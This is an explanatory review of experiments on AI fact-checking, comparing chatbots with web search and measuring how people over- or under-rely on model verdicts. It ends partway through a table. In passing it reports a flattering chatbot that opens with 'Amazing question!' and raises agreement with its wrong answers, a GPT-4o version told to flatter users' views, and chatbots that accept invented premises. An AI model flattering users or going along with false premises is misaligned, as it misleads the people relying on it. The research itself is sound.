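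In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 US participants, Renault and colleagues also found that fact checks by Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate. The improvement was about as large as professional fact checks have produced in other studies, though comparing across studies is weaker than a direct test. The right answer can be uncertain for the posts that people actually ask about. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites an updated analysis of 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

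### Telling readers that an AI did the checking

Readers might also respond to the stated source of a fact check, regardless of its content. The 2023 experiment cannot isolate this effect, because DeVerna and colleagues told participants when a fact check came from ChatGPT but did not tell those who saw a human fact check that it came from a person. Several teams have varied the stated source.

*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people in total. Fact checks improved discernment even when readers knew AI was involved, including among people without a favourable view of AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compares warnings attributed to AI, professional fact-checkers, the social media platform and other users. All four reduced trust in false information among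 the 2,049 participants, and the AI warning was slightly more effective than the others.

The advantage of AI fact checks may depend on the reader's politics. In an experiment described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), Shan, Thatcher and Wattal showed social media posts to 370 people in the United States and Britain. AI fact checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the news source's reputation. Like Horne's result, this finding concerns belief in false news, so it doesn't establish whether an AI label also makes people doubt true news.

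The effect of a fact check may also depend on the subject of the news. In *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, Kim and Lee (2025) ran separate experiments in South Korea and the United States, telling participants that either AI or human experts had done the check. Their findings suggest that AI suits hard news, where the facts are more straightforward and readers value its apparent objectivity, while human checkers are better suited to soft news, which involves more subjective judgement.

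Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes a study in which Liao, Sundar and colleagues showed six headlines to 291 US residents. Participants trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and people more to piece together evidence from several sources. They assumed that AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and the two views roughly cancelled out. This could help explain why other studies disagree about which checker people prefer. For example, in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) report an experiment with 480 people, in which readers rated AI fact checks lower in quality than human ones but rated human–AI collaborations higher. These ratings do not measure accuracy, however, and people may learn from a fact check they rate poorly.

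Some researchers hope that AI's reputation for impartiality will make fact checks more acceptable across party lines. Moon and Kahlor (2025) found in *Fact-checking in the age of AI* that an AI label changed how strongly partisan bias affected readers' acceptance of a fact check, and they see such labels as a way to reduce polarisation. But individual AI products can develop political reputations. When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had written the fact check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

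## People free to search the web or question a chatbot

Si and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same ten Wikipedia paragraphs, but people who check a claim on their own must decide what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. A bad search can leave them worse informed than if they hadn't searched. Chatbot users must also decide what to ask and whether to check the answer.

### Searching for fresh news stories

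In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. They used popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, and in four experiments participants saw them within three days of publication. Fact-checking organisations were unlikely to have covered the stories yet, so the team paid six professional fact-checkers to rate them and used the most common rating as the reference answer. Participants rated each article's main claim as true, as false or misleading, or as something they could not determine.

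In the first and fifth experiments, the researchers told one group to search online before answering and gave another group no such instruction. In the other three, each participant rated an article, searched online, and then rated it again.

| Experiment | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
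| Second | Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| Third (months after publication) | Before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| Fourth (COVID-19 stories) | Before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| Fifth (Google search required) | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

(All figures are changes in percentage points. The last column is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones.)

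In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the first, the share who rated a false article true rose from about 30% to 36%. The third experiment reused the articles from the second experiment three to six months later, after fact checks had time to appear, and the effect was about the same size.

The effect on discernment is less consistent. In comparisons between separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles slightly more than belief in false ones. When the same people answered before and after searching, it raised belief in false articles more. Judging by the p-values that Aslett and colleagues report, only the five-point fall in discernment in the second experiment is statistically significant. The before-and-after experiments also had no group that reassessed the articles without searching, although people's wish to be consistent should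 have made them reluctant to change their answers.

The overall effect of searching therefore depends on how many of the articles people look up are true. If nine in ten were true, the first experiment's figures imply that searching would add about six correct judgements per hundred, counting any answer except "true" as correct for a false article. On the same figures, searching stops helping when fewer than 44% of the articles are true. If people mostly search when a story looks suspicious, the share of false stories will be higher and the benefit smaller. Aslett and colleagues argue that media literacy programmes should give particular weight to the increase in false beliefs, because the programmes recommend searching to reduce such beliefs.

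Searching seems to change people's beliefs largely by providing corroboration. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". In the fifth experiment, searching raised belief in true stories by 23 points when they came from low-quality sites and by 9 points when they came from mainstream sites. Someone who finds the same story elsewhere has more reason to believe it, but low-quality sites often copy false stories from one another.

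### What people type and what they find

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Of the people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, and neither rose nor fell among those who saw only very reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause, because people who get poor results may differ in other ways from those who get good ones.

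The wording of a search query strongly affects whether it returns unreliable sites. One false article predicted an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the full phrase, so searching for it led people to pages written only by supporters of the article's claim. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void.

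Pasting in the headline or web address of a false article had a similar effect. Of these searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. But these searches made up only about 9% of the total and roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site. If they had returned unreliable sites at the same 21% rate as other searches, the number of searches with an unreliable result would have fallen by only about a fifth.

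Better search habits are also hard to teach. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalyzes Aslett and colleagues' data and adds further studies. It again finds that people who copy the headline's words into their queries tend to get worse results and believe more false news. Tips on searching better had little effect on what people typed or believed. Encouraging people to read all the search results before writing a query looked somewhat promising, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

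Other experiments on searching give mixed results. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* also reports that encouraging people to search raised belief in both true and false news, while showing them the full article or its source improved discernment. The 104 participants in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found false videos less credible after searching the internet. But they had doubted the videos from the start, and the drop in their ratings does not show whether searching would also have made them doubt accurate videos. When that study appeared in 2023, there was also far more reliable material about COVID-19 than there had been about Aslett and colleagues' two-day-old stories.

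The professional fact-checkers often disagreed about those stories. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some participants whom the researchers counted as misled may therefore have had a defensible view. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers excluded articles whose rating depended on a single fact-checker.

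Badly chosen questions are a problem with chatbots as well as search engines. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied topics in health, finance and politics on Google, ChatGPT and the AI-powered version of Bing. People tended to ask narrow questions that reflected what they already believed, and the tools gave narrowly relevant answers that reinforced those beliefs. For instance, someone who asks about the dangers of a food will mostly read about dangers. Changing the tools to return broader information worked better than trying to change how people searched.

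### Chatbots and search on established political issues

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared chatbots with search engines in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 1,147 UK residents and randomly gave 584 a chatbot and 563 a search engine. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and none of them could search the web.

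Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with eight true and eight false statements on each of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much their ratings changed without research.

| | Chatbot | Search engine |
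|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement with true statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Change in agreement with false statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Minutes spent on both topics | 17.9 | 19.8 |

Both tools made people's beliefs more accurate. The raw improvement was larger with the chatbot, but the difference almost disappears in the researchers' statistical model, which also uses the topics that people had not researched. On the model's scale, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on average, and the chatbot's effect was 0.02 larger than the search engine's.

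The 95% interval around that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Relative to the average effect of 0.26, the chatbot's benefit could plausibly have been about a third smaller than the search engine's or about 50% larger. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible. They argue that their interval supports equality because it contains that whole range, but to establish equality, the interval would have to fit inside the range. The trial makes a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely, but its results are consistent with both equal performance and a moderate advantage for either tool.

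The gains were equal, but they were also small. Before doing any research, participants agreed with true statements about one point more than with false ones, and the changes in the table widened that gap by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. One reason may be that they had about nine minutes for each topic, or roughly 34 seconds per statement. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner, which saved them less than 10% of the time, whereas Si and colleagues' participants took less than half as long with a ready-made explanation as with passages. Writing questions and reading several replies takes longer than reading a ready-made explanation.

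Some of the reference answers are doubtful. The statement that renewables provide 50% of UK energy is marked true, although they provide about half of the country's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy. The statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates is marked false, although some researchers have claimed this. A participant who learned the facts would lose marks on both. These errors affect both groups, so they do not obviously favour either tool, but they make the gains from research look smaller and could hide a real difference between the tools.

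As with GPT-3.5's explanations, an average gain can hide errors that people picked up from the chatbot. Two tools with the same average gain could mislead people about different statements.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would do more harm if told to flatter the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen position. Neither version changed factual beliefs differently from ordinary GPT-4o. However, the researchers told the persuasive version to use only accurate information, so the trial does not show how a chatbot that argues for falsehoods would affect beliefs.

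The UK AI Security Institute, in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is reasonable for issues such as immigration and climate change, because the models' training data included years of reporting on them. It doesn't extend to very recent news, which a model without web access has no information about.

The same difference in subject matter helps explain why searching reduced false beliefs in the UK trial and increased them in Aslett and colleagues' experiments. A search for the size of the prison population will turn up official figures, but a search for a two-day-old story from an obscure site may turn up only copies of it. The UK participants also saw bare statements, without a supporting article from which to take search terms.

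The trial does not settle how chatbots that search the web compare with ordinary search, which is now a more practical question. A Chinese experiment with participants from four levels of schooling included both Baidu search and GPT-4o with retrieval. Many ordinary search engines now also place an AI summary above the links.

### A chatbot that teaches from news articles

A second experiment appears to contradict the UK trial. *The News with ChatGPT* reports that, among 921 people in the United States and India, those who got their news through GPT-4o said they learned more but were worse at recognising misinformation. The drop in recognition was largest among people who talked with a chatbot.

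The supplement to Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* describes a design quite different from that of the UK trial. The researchers used GPT-4o to find news articles about political parties and issues in the 2024 elections. One group discussed those articles with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and a second group got them as a plain list. A third group discussed articles from Google News with Llama, and the comparison group got the Google News articles as a list.

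| What people used | Knowledge | Misinformation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's articles as a list | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o's articles through a chatbot | +0.41 | −0.19 |
| Google News articles through a chatbot | +0.33 | −0.06 |

(Changes are in standard deviations, compared with the Google News list.)

Both chatbots clearly raised participants' knowledge. The researchers had given Llama the quiz questions that participants had already attempted and told it to guide people towards better answers without stating the answers. Part of the gain therefore comes from coaching for a particular test, which people seldom get when they look something up for themselves.

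The misinformation result is much less certain. Only the −0.19 for the chatbot using articles chosen by GPT-4o is statistically significant, and only barely. It is not clearly different from the −0.06 for the other chatbot, so there is little evidence that GPT-4o's choice of articles caused the effect.

It is unclear whether the result shows benefit or harm, because Jaidka and Furniturewala label the outcome score "susceptibility" in one table and "discernment" in another. A negative number would mean improvement under the first label and harm under the second. The figures by gender do not settle which label is right, because neither reading fits everything in the abstract. For the chatbot with GPT-4o's articles, the score fell by 0.33 among men and rose by 0.09 among women. If the score measures discernment, the chatbot did harm overall, as *The News with ChatGPT* reports, but the harm was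 among men, while the abstract says the decline was greater among people who were not men. If the score measures susceptibility, women did fare worse than men, but the chatbot made people less susceptible overall, contrary to the harm the paper reports.

Even if the chatbot reduced discernment, the two studies could both be right. The UK participants could ask a general-purpose model about anything it had learned, while Llama had to work from a fixed set of articles. When one participant asked how a policy programme would affect ordinary citizens, the chatbot replied that its articles gave no specific examples. The same project audited 592,008 articles and found that GPT-4o's news search returned less relevant and more controversial material than Google News. The UK researchers also compared chatbots with live searching, whereas Jaidka and Furniturewala compared them with a list of articles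 that someone else had chosen. The samples differed greatly too, as about 95% of the Indian participants reported a master's degree or a doctorate.

### Checking the chatbot with a search engine

Most people can search the web while using a chatbot, so its mistakes might matter less if they look up its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared beside a chatbot's answer, which the researchers made wrong for three questions, chosen at random, and right for the other three. A button next to the answer opened Google results for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded what they opened.

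People with access to a search engine still followed wrong answers and rejected right ones. Some participants checked every answer because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Others never saw a reason to check. Whether someone checked depended much more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. These attitudes are a poor basis for catching errors, because the people who most need to check are the least likely to do it.

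Participants also rarely opened the links that the chatbot gave with its answers. Those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

Consulting another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not. This difference may be due more to the questions than to the tools, because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results mislead. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is a kind of animal rather than a single one. The researchers took the wrong options from common but misleading search results, so someone who searched quickly could easily find apparent support for one of them.

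The result is also a correlation, since participants chose whether and where to check. Those who asked a second AI may have been more careful or more skilled. People who were more familiar with chatbots and AI did better when the chatbot was wrong, which fits that explanation.

Tone also made a difference. Half the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants with a neutral chatbot did. Both chatbots gave the same facts, because the warm one only reworded the neutral one's answers.

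The experiment's chatbot was wrong half the time, far more often than current ones, and the questions were chosen to be difficult. The experiment therefore shows that people do not reliably notice which answers need checking, but it does not measure how often they are misled in ordinary use. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with similar results. People who answered medical questions with an AI's help checked other sources less often than people without it. Those who did search the web became more accurate, but the group with AI was still less accurate overall.

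### How accurate models with web search are

If people seldom catch a chatbot's errors, their own accuracy depends heavily on how often it is wrong. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which is much harder than deciding between true and false. An answer of "mostly false" counted as wrong if PolitiFact had rated the claim "false".

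The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each of the six ratings, this measure combines how often a model was right when it gave the rating with how many of the claims that deserved the rating received it. It averages the results, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

Models that relied on their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions built to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the scores of OpenAI's models, by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version. Google's Gemini models scored lower with search than without it and almost never cited a source.

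The largest gains came when a program searched a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave the model those that best matched each claim. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, in *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports that the best set-up scored 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models' main weakness is finding the right information rather than reasoning about it.

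But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six for 98% of claims, so a model could usually score well by copying the verdict. The result shows that models can recognise and use a published fact check, but not how well they would judge a claim that nobody has checked, even with other good evidence.

The web search results have the same problem. In 46% of its responses, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the answer. Its score was about 0.77, and adding the summaries raised it by another 0.16. Open search therefore gave this model most of the benefit of the curated database, although it gave Gemini none. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

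Same-day news is a stricter test because no fact check exists yet. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on that day's reports from six regional BBC services. A few hours after the events, the best chatbots answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. This is a large improvement on the ChatGPT of January 2023, which could not search the web.

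The best chatbots scored 11% to 13% lower when they had no answer options to choose from, which is closer to ordinary use. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other services, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited the English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. More than 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right source. When it did find one, it often extracted the correct answer. This finding agrees with that of DeVerna and colleagues.

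Chatbots did far worse on questions that took something false for granted. Those that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of these right, and the weakest accepted invented facts 64% of the time. People who have just read a false story are likely to ask such questions. They might ask "Why did the minister resign?", which assumes a resignation, instead of "Did the minister resign?", which invites the chatbot to check. The difference is similar to that between searching for "engineered famine" and searching for "famine".

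If people responded to a chatbot as Si and colleagues' participants responded to GPT-3.5's explanations, they would judge about 82% of claims correctly if the chatbot was right 90% of the time, and 61% if it was right half the time. The same chatbot could be that accurate or that inaccurate for the same person, depending on how they worded the question.

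## Which parts of an assistant's output help, and whether people improve on the model

A chatbot that searches the web can show its user the search results, quotations from them, its reasoning, a verdict and how confident it is. Most of the experiments described so far gave people a fixed combination of these, so it is hard to tell which parts helped and which did harm. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested different combinations. Their model was more accurate than the people using it, so they also examined whether people could improve on its accuracy.

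The researchers used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The example they give of a typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view became the reference answer. The participants were recruited through Prolific, not selected for fact-checking skill, and could all search the web.

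The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence score, which could range from 50% to 100%. Verdicts with higher confidence scores were more often right.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

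In the first wave of experiments, 475 people checked the sentences without AI help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model. A majority vote among the five or so people who rated each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the model's.

But people did better than the model on the sentences where it was least confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the model's for the other 1,638. This combination was 89.3% accurate, significantly better than the model alone.

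This gain of 1.6 percentage points amounts to about 30 sentences. People judged only 15% of the sentences, so the gain could not have been very large. Even if they had made no mistakes, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%. The team also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it is, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the model.

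### What each part of the output does

In the second wave, ten separate groups of about 72 people each rated sentences on which the model was unsure. One group had no help. Another saw the model's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the quotations the model had selected as evidence. Six saw different combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

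The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 least certain sentences for the displays with the most detailed results.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
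| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The "about" figures follow from other results in the paper. One caption gives 69.3% for people without help, but 67.3% is the figure in the statistical appendix, and it agrees with the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Quoted evidence was the only display that raised overall accuracy significantly. It helped when the model's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model can find useful pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, in which case a reader who sees only the pages may do better.

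Showing the model's reasoning with its verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 16 when the model was wrong. Adding a confidence score made little difference. People also over-relied on the model when they saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning. The evidence for over-reliance on a verdict alone fell just short of statistical significance. People who saw two opposing outputs did no better than people without help. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and many may have ignored it.

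The evidence that quotations help (p = .023) is weaker than it looks, because the team compared nine displays with the group that had no help. If none of the displays had an effect and the nine comparisons were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. A standard correction for nine comparisons requires a p-value below about .006. Quoted evidence was also not significantly better than evidence with reasoning and a verdict.

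A related experiment doubled people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. People with quoted evidence scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, a difference that was not significant. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the assistant's reasoning and verdict. The harm from wrong verdicts is much better established than the benefit of quotations, because it has a p-value below .001 and would remain significant after the correction.

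All nine displays also made people slower than without help. People took longest when they saw only the search results, possibly because they read them more carefully when they had no other help.

These results agree with the earlier comparison of explanations and passages. Adding reasoning and a verdict to quoted evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. Accuracy would be equal with the two displays if the model were right about 74% of the time, close to the 70% in Si and colleagues' data. On these 280 sentences the model was right 60.5% of the time, so accuracy was higher with quotations alone. Across all 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7% of the time. If people reacted the same way there, accuracy would be 3 or 4 points higher with the reasoning and verdict added.

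The best display therefore depends on whether someone has already removed the claims the model is confident about. A company that checks text in bulk can remove them and show its raters only the evidence for the rest, but someone using a chatbot at home sees easy and difficult claims mixed together.

### How the combined accuracy reached 91.3%

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the quoted-evidence condition with 264 people and collected more ratings. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote on 84.5%. Using these votes for the doubtful sentences and the model for the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%.

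Much of this improvement came from voting. With one evidence-assisted person per sentence, the total would have been about 89.8%. Voting helps because people make different mistakes. Five people, each right 75% of the time and making mistakes independently, would reach about 90% by majority vote. The actual figure was lower, at 84.5%, which suggests that many people misjudged the same sentences.

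The comparison with the earlier 89.3% also doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence, because people from the previous experiments could take part again, and some of them had practice that the unassisted raters in the first wave lacked. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a later wave with more practised raters the evidence no longer helped. The 91.3% result shows that a model and several people together can be more accurate than the model alone, but not that one person with the model's help would be. Across the full set of sentences, even assisted people remained less accurate than the model.

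### Giving people only a probability

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reduced the assistant's output to a single number, its estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Participants saw this estimate alongside the statement, which was based on Wikipedia, and a link to a Google search. They then gave their own probability, which counted as an answer of "true" if it was above 50%. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities also improved their chance of winning $20. They learned the correct answer after each statement.

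The estimates came from GPT-4o without web access. The researchers first calibrated them so that, for example, 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. For the first stage, in July 2024, they recruited 1,501 people who were broadly representative of US adults in sex, age and ethnicity. Each person judged 30 statements.

Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the estimate x. They compare it with what the person would score by copying the AI. If x is 81%, someone who answers "true" will be right 81% of the time. If x is 24%, someone who answers "false" will be right 76% of the time. In general, copying gives an accuracy of

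max(x, 1 − x).

A person who weighs the evidence properly should do at least this well, because they know x and may know something else, and they would depart from the AI's answer only when that other information was strong enough. If V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x), people are giving the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own view, and they would be more accurate if they ignored their own judgement.

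| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from copying the AI | People's accuracy, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People who saw the AI's estimates did better than the AI alone when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. These differences nearly cancelled out overall, with people scoring 73.5% and the AI alone 73.3%.

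### Five ways of dividing the work

The shape of V(x) suggests leaving the cases the AI is confident about to the AI and giving people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tested the predictions in September 2024 with new participants, who made 80,000 judgements. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each way of dividing the work.

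| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three values: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
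| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(Where the AI decided a case, the researchers used its expected accuracy, max(x, 1 − x).)

When people made every decision, seeing the AI's estimate raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Showing the estimate as one of three coarse values worked just as well as showing the exact figure, so a traffic-light display would lose almost no accuracy. People with the AI's help were still about a point less accurate than the AI alone. The two arrangements in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about were about 1.5 points more accurate than the AI alone.

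Within those two arrangements, however, showing people the estimate added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. This is because the estimate is most informative when it is close to 0% or 100%, and the AI had already decided those cases. The remaining estimates lay between roughly one third and two thirds. V(x) is fairly flat across that range, so people do about as well knowing only the average for the group as knowing the exact estimate for each statement.

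Leaving the confident cases to the AI reduced effort more than it improved accuracy. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided every case themselves after seeing the AI's estimate. Handing over the confident cases cut the average human time per statement by more than half.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a statistical classifier that combined the AI's estimate with each person's own assessment. It scored 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% from the best division of work. These participants apparently had little information to add to the AI's, however well the two were combined.

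### Why people discounted the model

People might give the AI too little weight because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two explanations by modelling how participants combined their own information with the AI's estimate. Correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

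The raw answers also show overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. By contrast, radiologists in earlier research gave AI too little weight but were not overconfident about their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but trust outside advice less.

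Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 100% than on one with an estimate of 50%. This did little harm to their own judgement, except perhaps on statements the AI rated as probably false.

### The same calculation with a newer model

GPT-4o without web search is a weak fact-checker by current standards. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. They collected its estimates for 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024.

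| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add only 0.4 points to overall accuracy before rounding. Most of those statements have estimates near the edge of the range in which people do better, so people have only a slight advantage on them.

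The projection is much more favourable for people who want to make their own decisions. People without an AI estimate scored 68.9%, and seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates would raise their accuracy by about 14 points, compared with the 3.5-point gain from GPT-4o. They would still score about 3 points lower than if they copied GPT-5.6 Sol every time.

The assumption that people would respond in the same way is questionable. In 2024, participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they often had information that the AI lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol can search too, and the statements it is uncertain about may be those that a search doesn't settle. People may then do worse on them than the 2024 results suggest, and even the 0.4-point contribution would be an overestimate.

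Errors in the reference answers are a bigger problem for the newer model. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the reference answer and found that 12 of the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion holds for all the disagreements, the model's real error rate is about 5% rather than 14%. The sample is small, but a separate check of 50 random statements also found three with the wrong label and three that could not be verified. With about one label in eight in doubt, the test can't reliably show whether people improve on a model this accurate.

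### Relying too much and too little at the same time

Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on their model, while Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave theirs too little weight. These findings are compatible because the same people can rely too much on a model when it is wrong and also give it too little weight on claims where it is confident, most of which it gets right.

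For example, suppose a calibrated model is 90% sure of its verdict on each of 100 claims, so it is right on 90 and wrong on 10. The percentages below are invented.

| | Model right (90 claims) | Model wrong (10 claims) | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 65% | 50% | 63.5 |
| People with the model | 85% | 25% | 79 |
| Copying the model | 100% | 0% | 90 |

These people over-rely on the model: its wrong verdicts cut their accuracy on the last 10 claims from 50% to 25%, which loses them 2.5 correct answers. They also reject some of its correct verdicts, which loses them another 13.5. Overall they score 79, and they would have scored 90 by copying the model.

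Similarly, in the DeepMind experiment, people who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did much worse than unaided people when the model was wrong, yet they still rejected about 14% of its correct verdicts. Both problems arise because people cannot tell well enough which verdicts are right. A warning that makes them more sceptical of every verdict would reduce over-reliance but increase discounting. With an accurate model, this would probably lower their overall score.

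### Showing how sure the model is

A better remedy would be to show people which answers to doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

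One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A third saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red. The comparison group saw the answer alone.

| Display | Final accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
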